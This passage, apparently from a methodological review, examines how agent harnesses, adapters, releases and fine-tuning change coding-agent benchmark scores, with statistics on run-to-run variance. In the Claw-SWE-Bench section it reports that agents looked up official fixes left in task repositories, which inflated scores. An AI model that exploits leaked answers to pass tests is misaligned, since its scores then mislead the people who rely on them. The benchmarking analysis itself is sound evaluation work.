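MLE-bench had allowed OpenHands 500 steps. Cai and colleagues found no consistent gain from doubling or tripling the hours and steps, but they tested this with AIDE, and OpenHands might have benefited more.

The comparison with AIDE in ML-Dev-Bench shows how a weaker model can obscure a harness's effect. Hamdi and colleagues' best result has a similar problem. The study's highest scores came from a version of SimpleAgent in which one model writes the code and another tests it. This version used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, neither of which ran in OpenHands or the ordinary SimpleAgent. Fable had already scored highest of 15 models when writing code in a single reply. The gain could therefore come from the separate tester, the stronger models, or both. Hamdi and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

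OpenHands' default instructions assume that it is doing software development. Kumar and colleagues counted 16 sections in its basic system prompt, three of which deal specifically with code quality, version control and pull requests. They left these three in for the molecular simulations, although they were irrelevant to the task. This probably did little harm, since OpenHands with Opus had the best score in the study.

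Settings can also change without the researcher noticing. Imajuku and colleagues set some models to high reasoning effort but warn that OpenHands' configuration takes precedence. A model in OpenHands may therefore have reasoned less than the same model in the simple loop, which would make OpenHands look worse than it is.

Using an old version of OpenHands is a problem mainly when it is older than the rest of the experiment. Cai and colleagues copied OpenHands 0.34.0 from its repository in May 2025, the month it was released. A 2026 paper that used the same version would be comparing V0 with current agents. Moving to V1 raised one Claude model's score but not another's, so old scores can't be corrected by adding a fixed amount.

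A version number can also be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues report "1.11.0", which could refer to the application or the SDK. In July 2026, the application was at 1.10.0 and the SDK was at 1.33.0. The harness was recent when the study came out in October if they meant the application, but many releases old if they meant the SDK.

Copying a published score is cheaper than running the baseline again. The original OpenHands paper copied the scores of competing agents on SWE-bench Lite.

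Copying a published score is especially tempting on MLE-bench, where one attempt can take a whole day. MLE-bench reports a medal rate of 4.4% for OpenHands with GPT-4o, from runs of up to 24 hours. ML-Master (2025), a specialised agent for the same Kaggle competitions, had a limit of 12 hours for each. OpenHands gained little from its longer limit because it often quit early. A newer model could have improved its score much more. Measuring what ML-Master's design contributes would require running OpenHands again with ML-Master's model and a 12-hour limit.

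Researchers can reuse results if the conditions match. Imajuku and colleagues ran OpenHands on all 40 contest problems but ALE-Agent on only ten. To compare the two, they rescored OpenHands' programs for those ten problems, using only the test cases also used for ALE-Agent.

### When an untuned agent is the right comparison

One could reply that much of this criticism sets too high a standard for a baseline. OpenHands is supposed to work on tasks its developers never thought of. If researchers rewrite its prompts, raise its limits and remove its finish action for each benchmark, they are testing a new specialised agent that shares some of OpenHands' code. An engineer with a new scheduling problem would probably install OpenHands and describe the problem without making such changes.

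The default agent is the right baseline for claims about what a user can expect from OpenHands, and ALE-Bench supports such a claim. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenHands as a user might set it up produced programs that most human contestants would beat, while ALE-Agent produced far better ones at about 30 times the cost. Early exits don't undermine this claim, because the user would have experienced them too.

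The reply works less well for some of the other weaknesses. A real user can choose the model, so a specialist agent that uses a strong model should be compared with OpenHands running the same model. A real user would also install the current version and wouldn't normally impose a limit of 50 steps. Leaving the agent untuned justifies keeping its default prompts and stopping rule, but not restrictions that the researchers added.

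The default OpenHands agent is also the wrong baseline for explaining why a specialized agent does better. To show that tree search finds better programs, researchers need to compare the agent with a version that lacks tree search but has the same prompts, persistence and spending. Imajuku and colleagues came closest to this by testing partial versions of ALE-Agent. Those tests are much better evidence about tree search than the OpenHands score is, although spending still differed ninefold.

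A paper can report both baselines at moderate extra cost. OpenHands with its default settings shows what a user would get without special effort. A second version, with the specialist's model and budget and a prompt that tells it to keep going, shows how much of the specialist's lead remains without those advantages. In ALE-Bench, the simple loop came within 66 points of ALE-Agent with expert advice, at almost the same cost.

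## How much of a score belongs to the harness

On Kumar and colleagues' simulation problems, the choice of harness explained almost none of the overall variation in scores, but it changed one model's success rate by 11.5 points. Larger comparisons from 2026 seem to disagree about the size of the effect. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of 23.8 points between the best and worst of six harnesses. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of only 4.9 points between five harnesses, compared with 16.8 points between the models it ran in a single harness.

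### Where 23.8 and 4.9 come from

Yao and colleagues ran eight models in six harnesses, and each combination attempted each of 106 office, data and programming tasks once. In one task, the agent reads a sales table and a policy document, then produces a summary file and a Word memo with matching totals. The harnesses were mostly general assistants such as OpenClaw and NanoBot, and did not include OpenHands. Each ran in its default configuration.

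The score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first is zero if the agent broke a security rule, the second measures how much of the task it completed, and the third is Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of how it went about the task. Averaged over all eight models, NanoBot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4.

Most of that gap didn't come from the model judge, since completion alone differed by 21.6 points. Run-to-run variation doesn't account for most of it either, because each average covers 848 attempts and that variation gives it a standard error of at most 1.7 points. But OpenClaw was well below the rest, and without it the gap shrinks to 14.8 points. The most common fault in failed runs, at 36.4%, was output in the wrong form, such as malformed JSON or missing rows. A harness that helps a model check its output files probably gains more here than on SWE-bench, where the adapter collects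 a patch from whatever files the agent edited.

Sun and colleagues tested agents on 152 professional tasks, such as simulating how plastic fills a mould, and counted a task as passed only if it earned full credit. GPT-5.5 passed 19.1% of tasks in Droid, a coding agent, and 24.0% in Codex, a difference of 4.9 points. In the OpenClaw harness, Grok 4.3 passed 4.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 21.1%, a difference of 16.8 points. They conclude that the model matters about three times as much as the harness.

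That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses go into it. Sun and colleagues give the number of models as 12, though their results table lists 14, and some of these are very weak on the benchmark. The best five span only 7.0 points. Their results also contain larger harness gaps than the 4.9:

| Model | Harnesses | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19.1% (Droid) | 24.0% (Codex) | 4.9 |
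| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 13.2% (Claude Code) | 20.4% (Cursor) | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Linux tasks only | 5 | 9.0% (OpenHands) | 16.7% (Claude Code) | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 7.2% (Codex) | 20.5% (OpenClaw) | 13.3 |

The comparison of models with harnesses includes only the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 rows. Codex led OpenClaw by 2.9 points with GPT-5.5 but trailed it by 13.3 with GPT-5.4, so a ranking of the two harnesses based on either model would be wrong for the other.

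OpenHands came last of the five harnesses that ran Sonnet 4.6. On the easiest group of tasks, its average partial credit was 31.9%, compared with 48% to 54% for the other four. Only 0.3% of its runs reached the five-hour time limit. Sun and colleagues gave every harness the same 14 desktop-control tools, which may have worked less well in OpenHands, but the scores can't show whether they did.

### How far an unchanged agent's score moves

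Most of the combinations in these two benchmarks ran only once, so some of the gaps between harnesses may come from random variation between runs. To measure this variation, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two research harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each set-up ten times without changing anything between runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up.

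Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely word every time, did not remove the variation. Servers process requests in changing batches and round numbers differently, which can change a word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. In the plotting example, a slightly different first search might lead the model to another file, and then to another fix.

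Between runs, individual task results change more than the total score does. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite in 2024, every score was between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet 32.7% of the tasks passed at least once. The *flip rate*, the share of tasks that pass in one of two runs and fail in the other, was about 12%. One run solved 17.9% of tasks on average and two runs together solved 23.9%, so 6.0% of tasks passed only in the second run. On average, an equal share passed only in the first, so the flips mostly cancelled out in the total.

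Some agents are much less consistent than others. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt in one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times.

### The smallest difference a comparison can detect

Suppose the same model runs once in each of two harnesses on the same n tasks. It passes b tasks only in harness A and c tasks only in harness B. Tasks with the same result in both don't affect the comparison, so:

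```
flip rate             d = (b + c) / n
difference in score     = (b − c) / n
```

If the harnesses are equally good, each flip is like a coin toss that favours A or B. There are dn tosses, and the net result of that many tosses has a standard deviation of √(dn). Dividing by n turns this into a difference in score:

```
standard error          ≈ √(d / n)
detectable difference   ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)
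```

A real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected four times in five. An observed difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. The real difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or chance would put the observed difference below that threshold more than one time in five.

At a flip rate of 13%, which is typical of the reruns described below, single runs give:

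| Tasks | Standard error (points) | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 14 |
| 152 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 445 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

For small task sets, even these figures are optimistic. With 45 tasks and a 13% flip rate, about six tasks flip. Six flips that all favour one harness are just significant under an exact test (p = 0.03), but five are not (p = 0.06). Liu and Han calculated that with 45 tasks and a similar flip rate, no difference, however large, would have an 80% chance of being detected.

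Repeating each run r times divides the standard error by √r, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues found in a power analysis that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. These figures correspond to a flip rate of about 22%. At 13%, about five runs of each harness would be enough to detect a 2-point gain.

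If five equally good harnesses each ran once on 152 tasks with a 13% flip rate, the best and worst would differ by about 4.8 points on average through chance alone. The 4.9-point gap for GPT-5.5 in Agents' Last Exam is therefore compatible with no harness effect, although Sun and colleagues repeated some of their runs, which reduces the role of chance, and the flip rate on their tasks could be higher or lower. By the same calculation, 14 equally good models would span about 7 points, so the 16.8-point gap between models is mostly real. The 13.3-point gap for GPT-5.4 very probably is too, at more than four standard errors.

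### OpenHands against Goose and OpenCode

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a small comparison of the OpenHands SDK, OpenCode and Goose, another open-source coding agent, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each harness ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. OpenHands and Goose also had a limit of 40 turns, but OpenCode had no setting for one. All three received nearly the same system prompt, so the comparison excludes most of the effect of the harnesses' own prompts.

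| Harness | Qwen: passed | MiniMax: passed | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

OpenHands and OpenCode passed the same number of tasks with each model. The largest gap was with MiniMax, where Goose differed from the other two by 8 points, or four tasks. With 50 tasks and one run each, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points, so the ties are weak evidence that OpenHands and OpenCode are equally good.

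The roughly 40-fold difference in token counts between Goose and OpenCode, which Vats and Golev emphasise, is doubtful. For OpenCode and OpenHands they added up input, output and cached tokens, but for Goose they had only the single total that the harness reports. With Qwen, that total is about 13,500 tokens per task, over an average of 18 turns. mini-SWE-agent has some of the shortest fixed text of any harness, about 800 tokens, and sending that text alone 18 times would take 14,400. Goose, which Vats and Golev describe as a heavyweight agent that loads the project's file tree in advance, can hardly have used less. Its total probably leaves out most of the history that is sent again each turn, perhaps by counting only the final request.

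OpenCode and OpenHands counted tokens the same way, so their figures are easier to compare. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax, though the uncertainty ranges overlap for both models.

The harnesses also failed in different ways. Adding the two models together gives 100 runs per harness:

| Outcome | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
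|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | 47 | 46 |
| Agent stopped by itself, tests failed | 35 | 31 | 18 |
| Reached the turn limit | 9 | No limit | 12 |
| Reached the time limit | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Harness exited with an error | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Infrastructure fault | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The solved counts here total six fewer runs than the pass rates imply. Vats and Golev's classification checks for errors before test results, so a run that fixed the problem and then timed out counts as a time-out here but as solved in the pass rates.

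OpenHands agents stopped with a wrong answer about half as often as the others, but hit limits and errors more often. Some of the 11 runs that ended in errors had also used up their turns, so 17 runs in total reached the 40-turn limit. Hamdi and colleagues had found the same pattern on engineering problems, where OpenHands often used up its budget before submitting.

Vats and Golev also split the runs in which the agent stopped by itself. They count the agent as having accepted a wrong solution if it called a finish tool, and as having given up if it didn't. By this count, Goose and OpenCode never accepted a wrong solution, and Vats and Golev conclude that Goose honestly admits when it is stuck. But a harness without a finish tool would get a count of zero however often its agent announced a fix that didn't work. Zero in 200 runs suggests that Goose and OpenCode had no such tool.

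### Liu and Han's reruns

Liu and Han were the first to compare several harnesses and judge the differences against reruns of the same harnesses. They tested Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, each largely as its developers ship it, with seven models. They did not test OpenHands, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

They divided the usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified into two sets. One has the 45 tasks that human annotators expected to take a programmer more than an hour, where a harness might be expected to help most. The other has the remaining 447, of which 445 could be scored. All seven models ran on the hard set. The table gives the number of tasks passed, with reruns after the comma:

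| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

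Each harness came first with some models. Averaged over all seven models, Claude Code was 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode, and neither lead was distinguishable from zero. Claude Code had no clear advantage even with Anthropic's own Opus 5.5.

Four of the models also ran on the larger set, where smaller differences are detectable:

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
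|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

In eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, the 90% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Liu and Han had planned a 10-point margin and tightened it to 5 after these runs, but they publish the intervals, so readers can apply their own margin. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which have the longest and shortest fixed text of the three harnesses, differed by 0.2 points on average, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

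A single run can be misleading even on 445 tasks. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have suggested a harness effect if it had been the only run. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed outcome between runs. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did switching to another harness. Switching to another model changed 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, reruns changed the outcome of 6% to 8% of tasks, and switching harnesses changed 7% to 8%.

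Equal flip rates don't prove that two harnesses are equally good. On 445 tasks, a 13% flip rate means about 58 flips, which could split 29 to 29, making the scores equal, or 40 to 18, putting one harness 5 points ahead. The intervals on the pass rates are better evidence against large differences.

Two further checks suggest that changing the harness left the model's behaviour much the same. Liu and Han compared which source files the agent edited, on a scale where 1 means the same files. Two runs of one harness scored 0.80, two runs in different harnesses 0.79, and runs of two different models 0.74. They also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. For the two Qwen models, pairs of harnesses had different results in both runs in 12 cases. The same harness won both times in 5 of them and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models instead,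 the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases, though with so few cases this could also be chance.

Results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar on other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### The exceptions

The clearest harness effect appeared with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Liu and Han attribute the gap to the *output cap*, the limit on the length of one reply. When replies hit the cap in Claude Code, as they did in 52 runs, it prompted the model to continue. OpenCode has no such prompt, so 34 of its runs ended with a reply cut off partway, and 33 of those failed.

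The cap may not explain the whole deficit. Liu and Han reran 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit the cap, twice with the old cap and twice with a larger one. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which was not a statistically significant increase. That is six or seven more tasks per run, or about 1.5 points over the whole set. A shorter time limit wasn't the cause, since no OpenCode run on these tasks reached it.

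OpenCode also had the largest lead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it passed 27 tasks in both runs while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points with an interval from 7 to 23. With the same model on the larger set, the two were less than 2 points apart. The 14-point lead was the most extreme result among 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, so it probably overstates the real advantage somewhat, but the rerun makes it unlikely that the lead was only luck.

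The effect of a setting can depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off thinking for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses, a rise within the noise. With Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, removing the editing tools, removing the shell, and using a release from a year earlier each changed the result by at most one task.

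### What the harness did to cost

Cost differed more than pass rates did, and again it depended on the model. These are average costs per attempt on the hard tasks, at the vendors' list prices:

| Model | Cheapest | Most expensive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | OpenCode | Claude Code | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | 1.5 |
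| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Code | OpenCode | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode | Claude Code | 1.1 |

The harnesses ranked in the same order by cost in the reruns with GLM and HY4 as in the first runs, so the cost gaps are more stable than most of the gaps in pass rate. Higher cost didn't clearly bring a higher pass rate. With GLM, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference within the noise, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode.

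The order changes partly because models differ in how many steps they take. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed many more steps than Claude Code. With GLM, the two took about the same number, so Claude Code's larger requests made it more expensive.

### Gaps too large for chance

Bjarnason and colleagues set out to study randomness, but their results also contain one of the largest harness effects on SWE-bench Verified, and with ten runs per set-up it is one of the best measured. They ran each model in nano-agent, a minimal harness of their own, and in R2E-Gym, which has more features. The averages at temperature zero were:

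| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.8% | 35.4% |

Switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score by 6 points and cut Devstral-2's by 28, almost half its score. Devstral-2 was by far the best of the three models in nano-agent. The experiment changed the whole harness, so it doesn't show which part was responsible. The difference may come from how the models were trained. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness's trajectories lost as much as 29 points in another. But DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym, and it scored no better there than in nano-agent at this temperature, and only 3 points better at its recommended temperature.

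Jason Starace (who was not part of the PaperBench team) found large gaps between harnesses on questions that require research in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. One harness was a simple loop, one wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

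The main result is a 28-point gap between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. This figure excludes the many Opus runs that a software fault ended in the two planning harnesses. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably between these two figures, since some of the lost runs would have succeeded. For GPT-5.5, which the fault didn't affect, the gap was 6 points on the harder questions and 4 on the easier ones.

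The harnesses also had different tools. The simple loop had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and reports the change as a confound. On questions that mostly require searching the web, a better search tool could explain much of the gain that seems to come from planning.

Other results show the same dependence on the model. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long multilingual tasks, reports pass rates for the same models in four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Different teams submit leaderboard entries and may have put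 different amounts of work into their set-ups, so this gap is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

### Which findings conflict

The results of Harness-Bench and Liu and Han's study are compatible, because mature coding agents can be nearly interchangeable for fixing bugs while general assistants differ a lot in office work. Liu and Han compared three widely used coding agents on tasks much like those the agents' developers test on. Harness-Bench compared general assistants on tasks they often failed because of the format of an output file. The way a harness is connected to a benchmark can also create a gap in scores, as happened in Claw-SWE-bench, another comparison of harnesses.

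Devstral-2's 28-point loss is harder to reconcile with a general claim that harnesses hardly matter, because it occurred on SWE-bench Verified itself. Liu and Han's limits of 2 to 5 points apply to their three harnesses and the models they tested, and don't cover a research harness that is poorly suited to a model.

The Agents' Last Exam result is consistent with Liu and Han's finding for GPT-5.5 only because it is too imprecise to contradict it. Its figure of 4.9 would fit either no effect or an effect of several points. Vats and Golev's pass rates are also so imprecise that they are compatible with almost any effect. On cost, Vats and Golev's factor of 40 does contradict Liu and Han's factor of at most 4, and the most likely explanation is the way Vats and Golev counted Goose's tokens.

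None of this evidence gives a limit on OpenHands' effect on scores as tight as Liu and Han's. OpenHands tied with OpenCode on Vats and Golev's 50 tasks, came last with Sonnet 4.6 in Agents' Last Exam, and led by about 3 points in Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs on slow applications, though that lead was not significant. Its loop and tools are much like those of Claude Code and OpenCode, so a reasonable guess is that its SWE-bench scores differ from theirs by a few points with most models. The exceptions are a reason not to assume this for a particular model.

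The studies disagree about whether stronger models depend less on their harness. Yao and colleagues found that the models with the highest average scores also varied least between harnesses. Starace had predicted the same, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from the planning harnesses than the smaller Claude models did. In PolyWorkBench, too, Opus 4.8's scores varied far more between harnesses than GLM-5.1's. Opus 5.5 varied little in Liu and Han's runs, but it passed about 94% of the larger task set, so a better harness could have added only about 6 points.

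## What makes two results comparable

Scores that two papers report for the same model, harness and benchmark can come from different experiments. Variation between runs usually explains a few points of the difference. How the researchers connected the harness to the benchmark, which release they installed, and what data the model was trained on can explain far more, but papers often omit these details.

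### The connection to the benchmark

The adapter alone can change a score by about 50 percentage points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general assistants such as OpenClaw on 350 GitHub issues in eight language groups. With the model GLM 5.1, OpenClaw resolved 19.3% of the tasks through a "bare" adapter and 71.2% through the full adapter. The bare adapter put the harness in the task's container, sent the task, and left the model to write its patch as text. These averages of three runs replace the 19.1% and 73.4% reported in the paper's first version, which Liu and Han cite.

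A text patch has to give the line number where each change starts, the number of lines it covers, and some unchanged lines around it. If the model miscounts, Git rejects the patch. This happened to 69.1% of the patches from the bare adapter. With the full adapter, the model edits the files with its tools, and the benchmark's software then gets the patch from Git. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

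Among the patches that applied, about 62% solved the task with the bare adapter and 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point gap therefore reflects the difficulty of writing a patch by hand, which has little to do with fixing bugs. Zheng and colleagues, who did not test OpenHands, found a difference of at most 24.3 points between harnesses once all seven had a full adapter, less than half the gap between the two adapters.

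The full adapter also collects a patch when the harness times out or crashes. An adapter that accepts only submitted answers would count those runs as failures. This could matter a lot for OpenHands, which often ran out of budget in the finite-element study.

An adapter built on the OpenHands SDK had an even larger effect on scores. In *CodeScout*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) made a small harness for finding the code that a bug fix needs to change. The agent has a terminal and must submit its list of files and functions through a special finish tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.8 out of 100 for finding the right files on SWE-bench Verified, but 82.0 when it was reminded to submit. The reminder raised GPT-5's score from 3.2 to 78.2. The researchers' own 14-billion-parameter model, trained in this harness, scored 68.6, so it would have looked far better than Claude if Claude had not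 been given the reminder.

The adapter usually prepares the task's container too. In the containers for 300 of the Claw-SWE-Bench tasks, the build software had removed later commits from Python repositories but not from those in other languages, so agents could look up the official fix in those repositories. After the researchers removed these commits, scores fell by 8.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.0 for Kimi 2.6 and 2.0 for Qwen 3.6-flash.

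### The release

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, a command-line agent from Alibaba, with one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with ten minutes per attempt. The resolve rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

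The opening prompt had grown by 8%, and the model made 18% more calls per task. Each call resends the history, so the extra calls meant roughly 39% more history to read. A single update could also greatly increase token use. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and resolved the same 26.0% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model.

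The resolve rate of individual releases ranged from about 23% to 39%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute this variation to changes in the code, because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. But the runs disagreed on the other 12.3%, which is enough that 35 identical releases, each run twice on 50 tasks, would spread over about 10 points by chance. The study is good evidence that token use grew, but this noise makes it weak evidence about whether any particular release got better or worse. It could also have missed a gradual improvement of a few points.

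Whether this applies to OpenHands "remains an open question", according to the paper, which counted releases of the OpenHands command-line tool (1.5 a week, compared with 10 for Qwen Code) but did not test its performance. The redesign from V0 to V1 helped a newer Claude model but not an older one, so a study that uses one older model throughout could miss such improvements. The safest assumption is that token counts from different OpenHands versions aren't comparable, and that scores may not be either.

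### Learning from OpenHands trajectories

Many open models learn to fix bugs from records of other models working in OpenHands, and their developers then test them in OpenHands. SWE-Gym, a 2024 project by Xingyao Wang, Neubig and others, was an early example. It provided 2,400 tasks with runnable tests from 11 Python projects. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with SWE-Gym reached 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

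The usual method is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, which Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, describe as standard for training agents. It works like this:

1. A strong model, the teacher, attempts a large set of training tasks in the harness.
2. The researchers run the tests and discard every trajectory whose patch fails.
3. A smaller model trains on the remaining trajectories, learning to produce the teacher's next action from the history up to that point.

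Zhao and colleagues used agents to build 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories, excluding those in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted 25,000 of the tasks five times each in OpenHands, with up to 100 turns per attempt. About 71,500 of the 125,000 attempts passed, and the team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, also measured in OpenHands, rose from 22% to 64%, although one passage of the paper gives the final score as 60%.

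The same model scored 54.8% when trained on trajectories collected in the same way from SWE-Gym's tasks. So 33 of the 42 points came from a training set with only 11 repositories, and the much larger one added 9. The model probably learned a lot about how to work as an agent, and perhaps about how to work in OpenHands specifically, but a test in OpenHands can't separate the two.

In *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) began with the same method, using Kimi-K2 as the teacher on SWE-Gym's tasks in OpenHands. Their two student models reached 43.0% and 35.2%. The students then attempted the tasks themselves. When a student failed, an expert model compared the attempt with the correct fix and wrote a hint, usually one sentence, and the student tried again. Training on the successful attempts raised the scores to 51.2% and 42.0%, compared with 44.0% and 38.0% when the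 students trained on their successes without hints. The training methods can be compared fairly in OpenHands because every score was measured in that harness.

Training can also teach a model a harness's limits. In CodeScout, the 14-billion-parameter model learned by trial and error and often ran out of turns without submitting anything, so the researchers added a reward for finishing on exactly the fourth turn, the last one allowed. That habit suits a four-turn harness but could make a model quit much too early in one that allows 200.

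### What happens in another harness

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four fine-tuned models and their untrained versions in four harnesses. The table gives each fine-tuned model's score on SWE-bench Verified, with the gain over the untrained version in the same harness:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego, trained on OpenHands trajectories | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (−10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
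| Nebius, trained on OpenHands trajectories | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |
| SERA, trained another way | 54.2% (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 35.8% (+17.4) | 26.4% (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1, trained on several formats | 50.5% (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) | 15.6% (+7.6) |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego dropped by 44 points in OpenCode, but mainly because OpenCode could not parse its tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action.

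The untrained models vary a lot between harnesses. Qwen3-32B, the model behind SWE-Lego, fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, losing 72% of its score. SWE-Lego lost only 29% of its score in the same move, and its gain from training was larger in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. These results count against the conclusion of Thangarajah and colleagues that fine-tuning ties a model to its training harness, which they base on the untrained models varying less. The Nebius model fits their conclusion better, since its gain from training shrank from 24.5 points to 6.4.

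The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores also come from other teams' published results. Those teams may have used different limits, which could account for part of any drop.

Their training experiment is easier to interpret. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code trajectories that each began with a written plan. When the model was tested without a separate planning stage, its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They describe this as a planning skill that transfers. Some of it may have transferred, but the gain was far larger in Claude Code, the harness used for training, and the 1.6-point gain in OpenCode could easily be chance.

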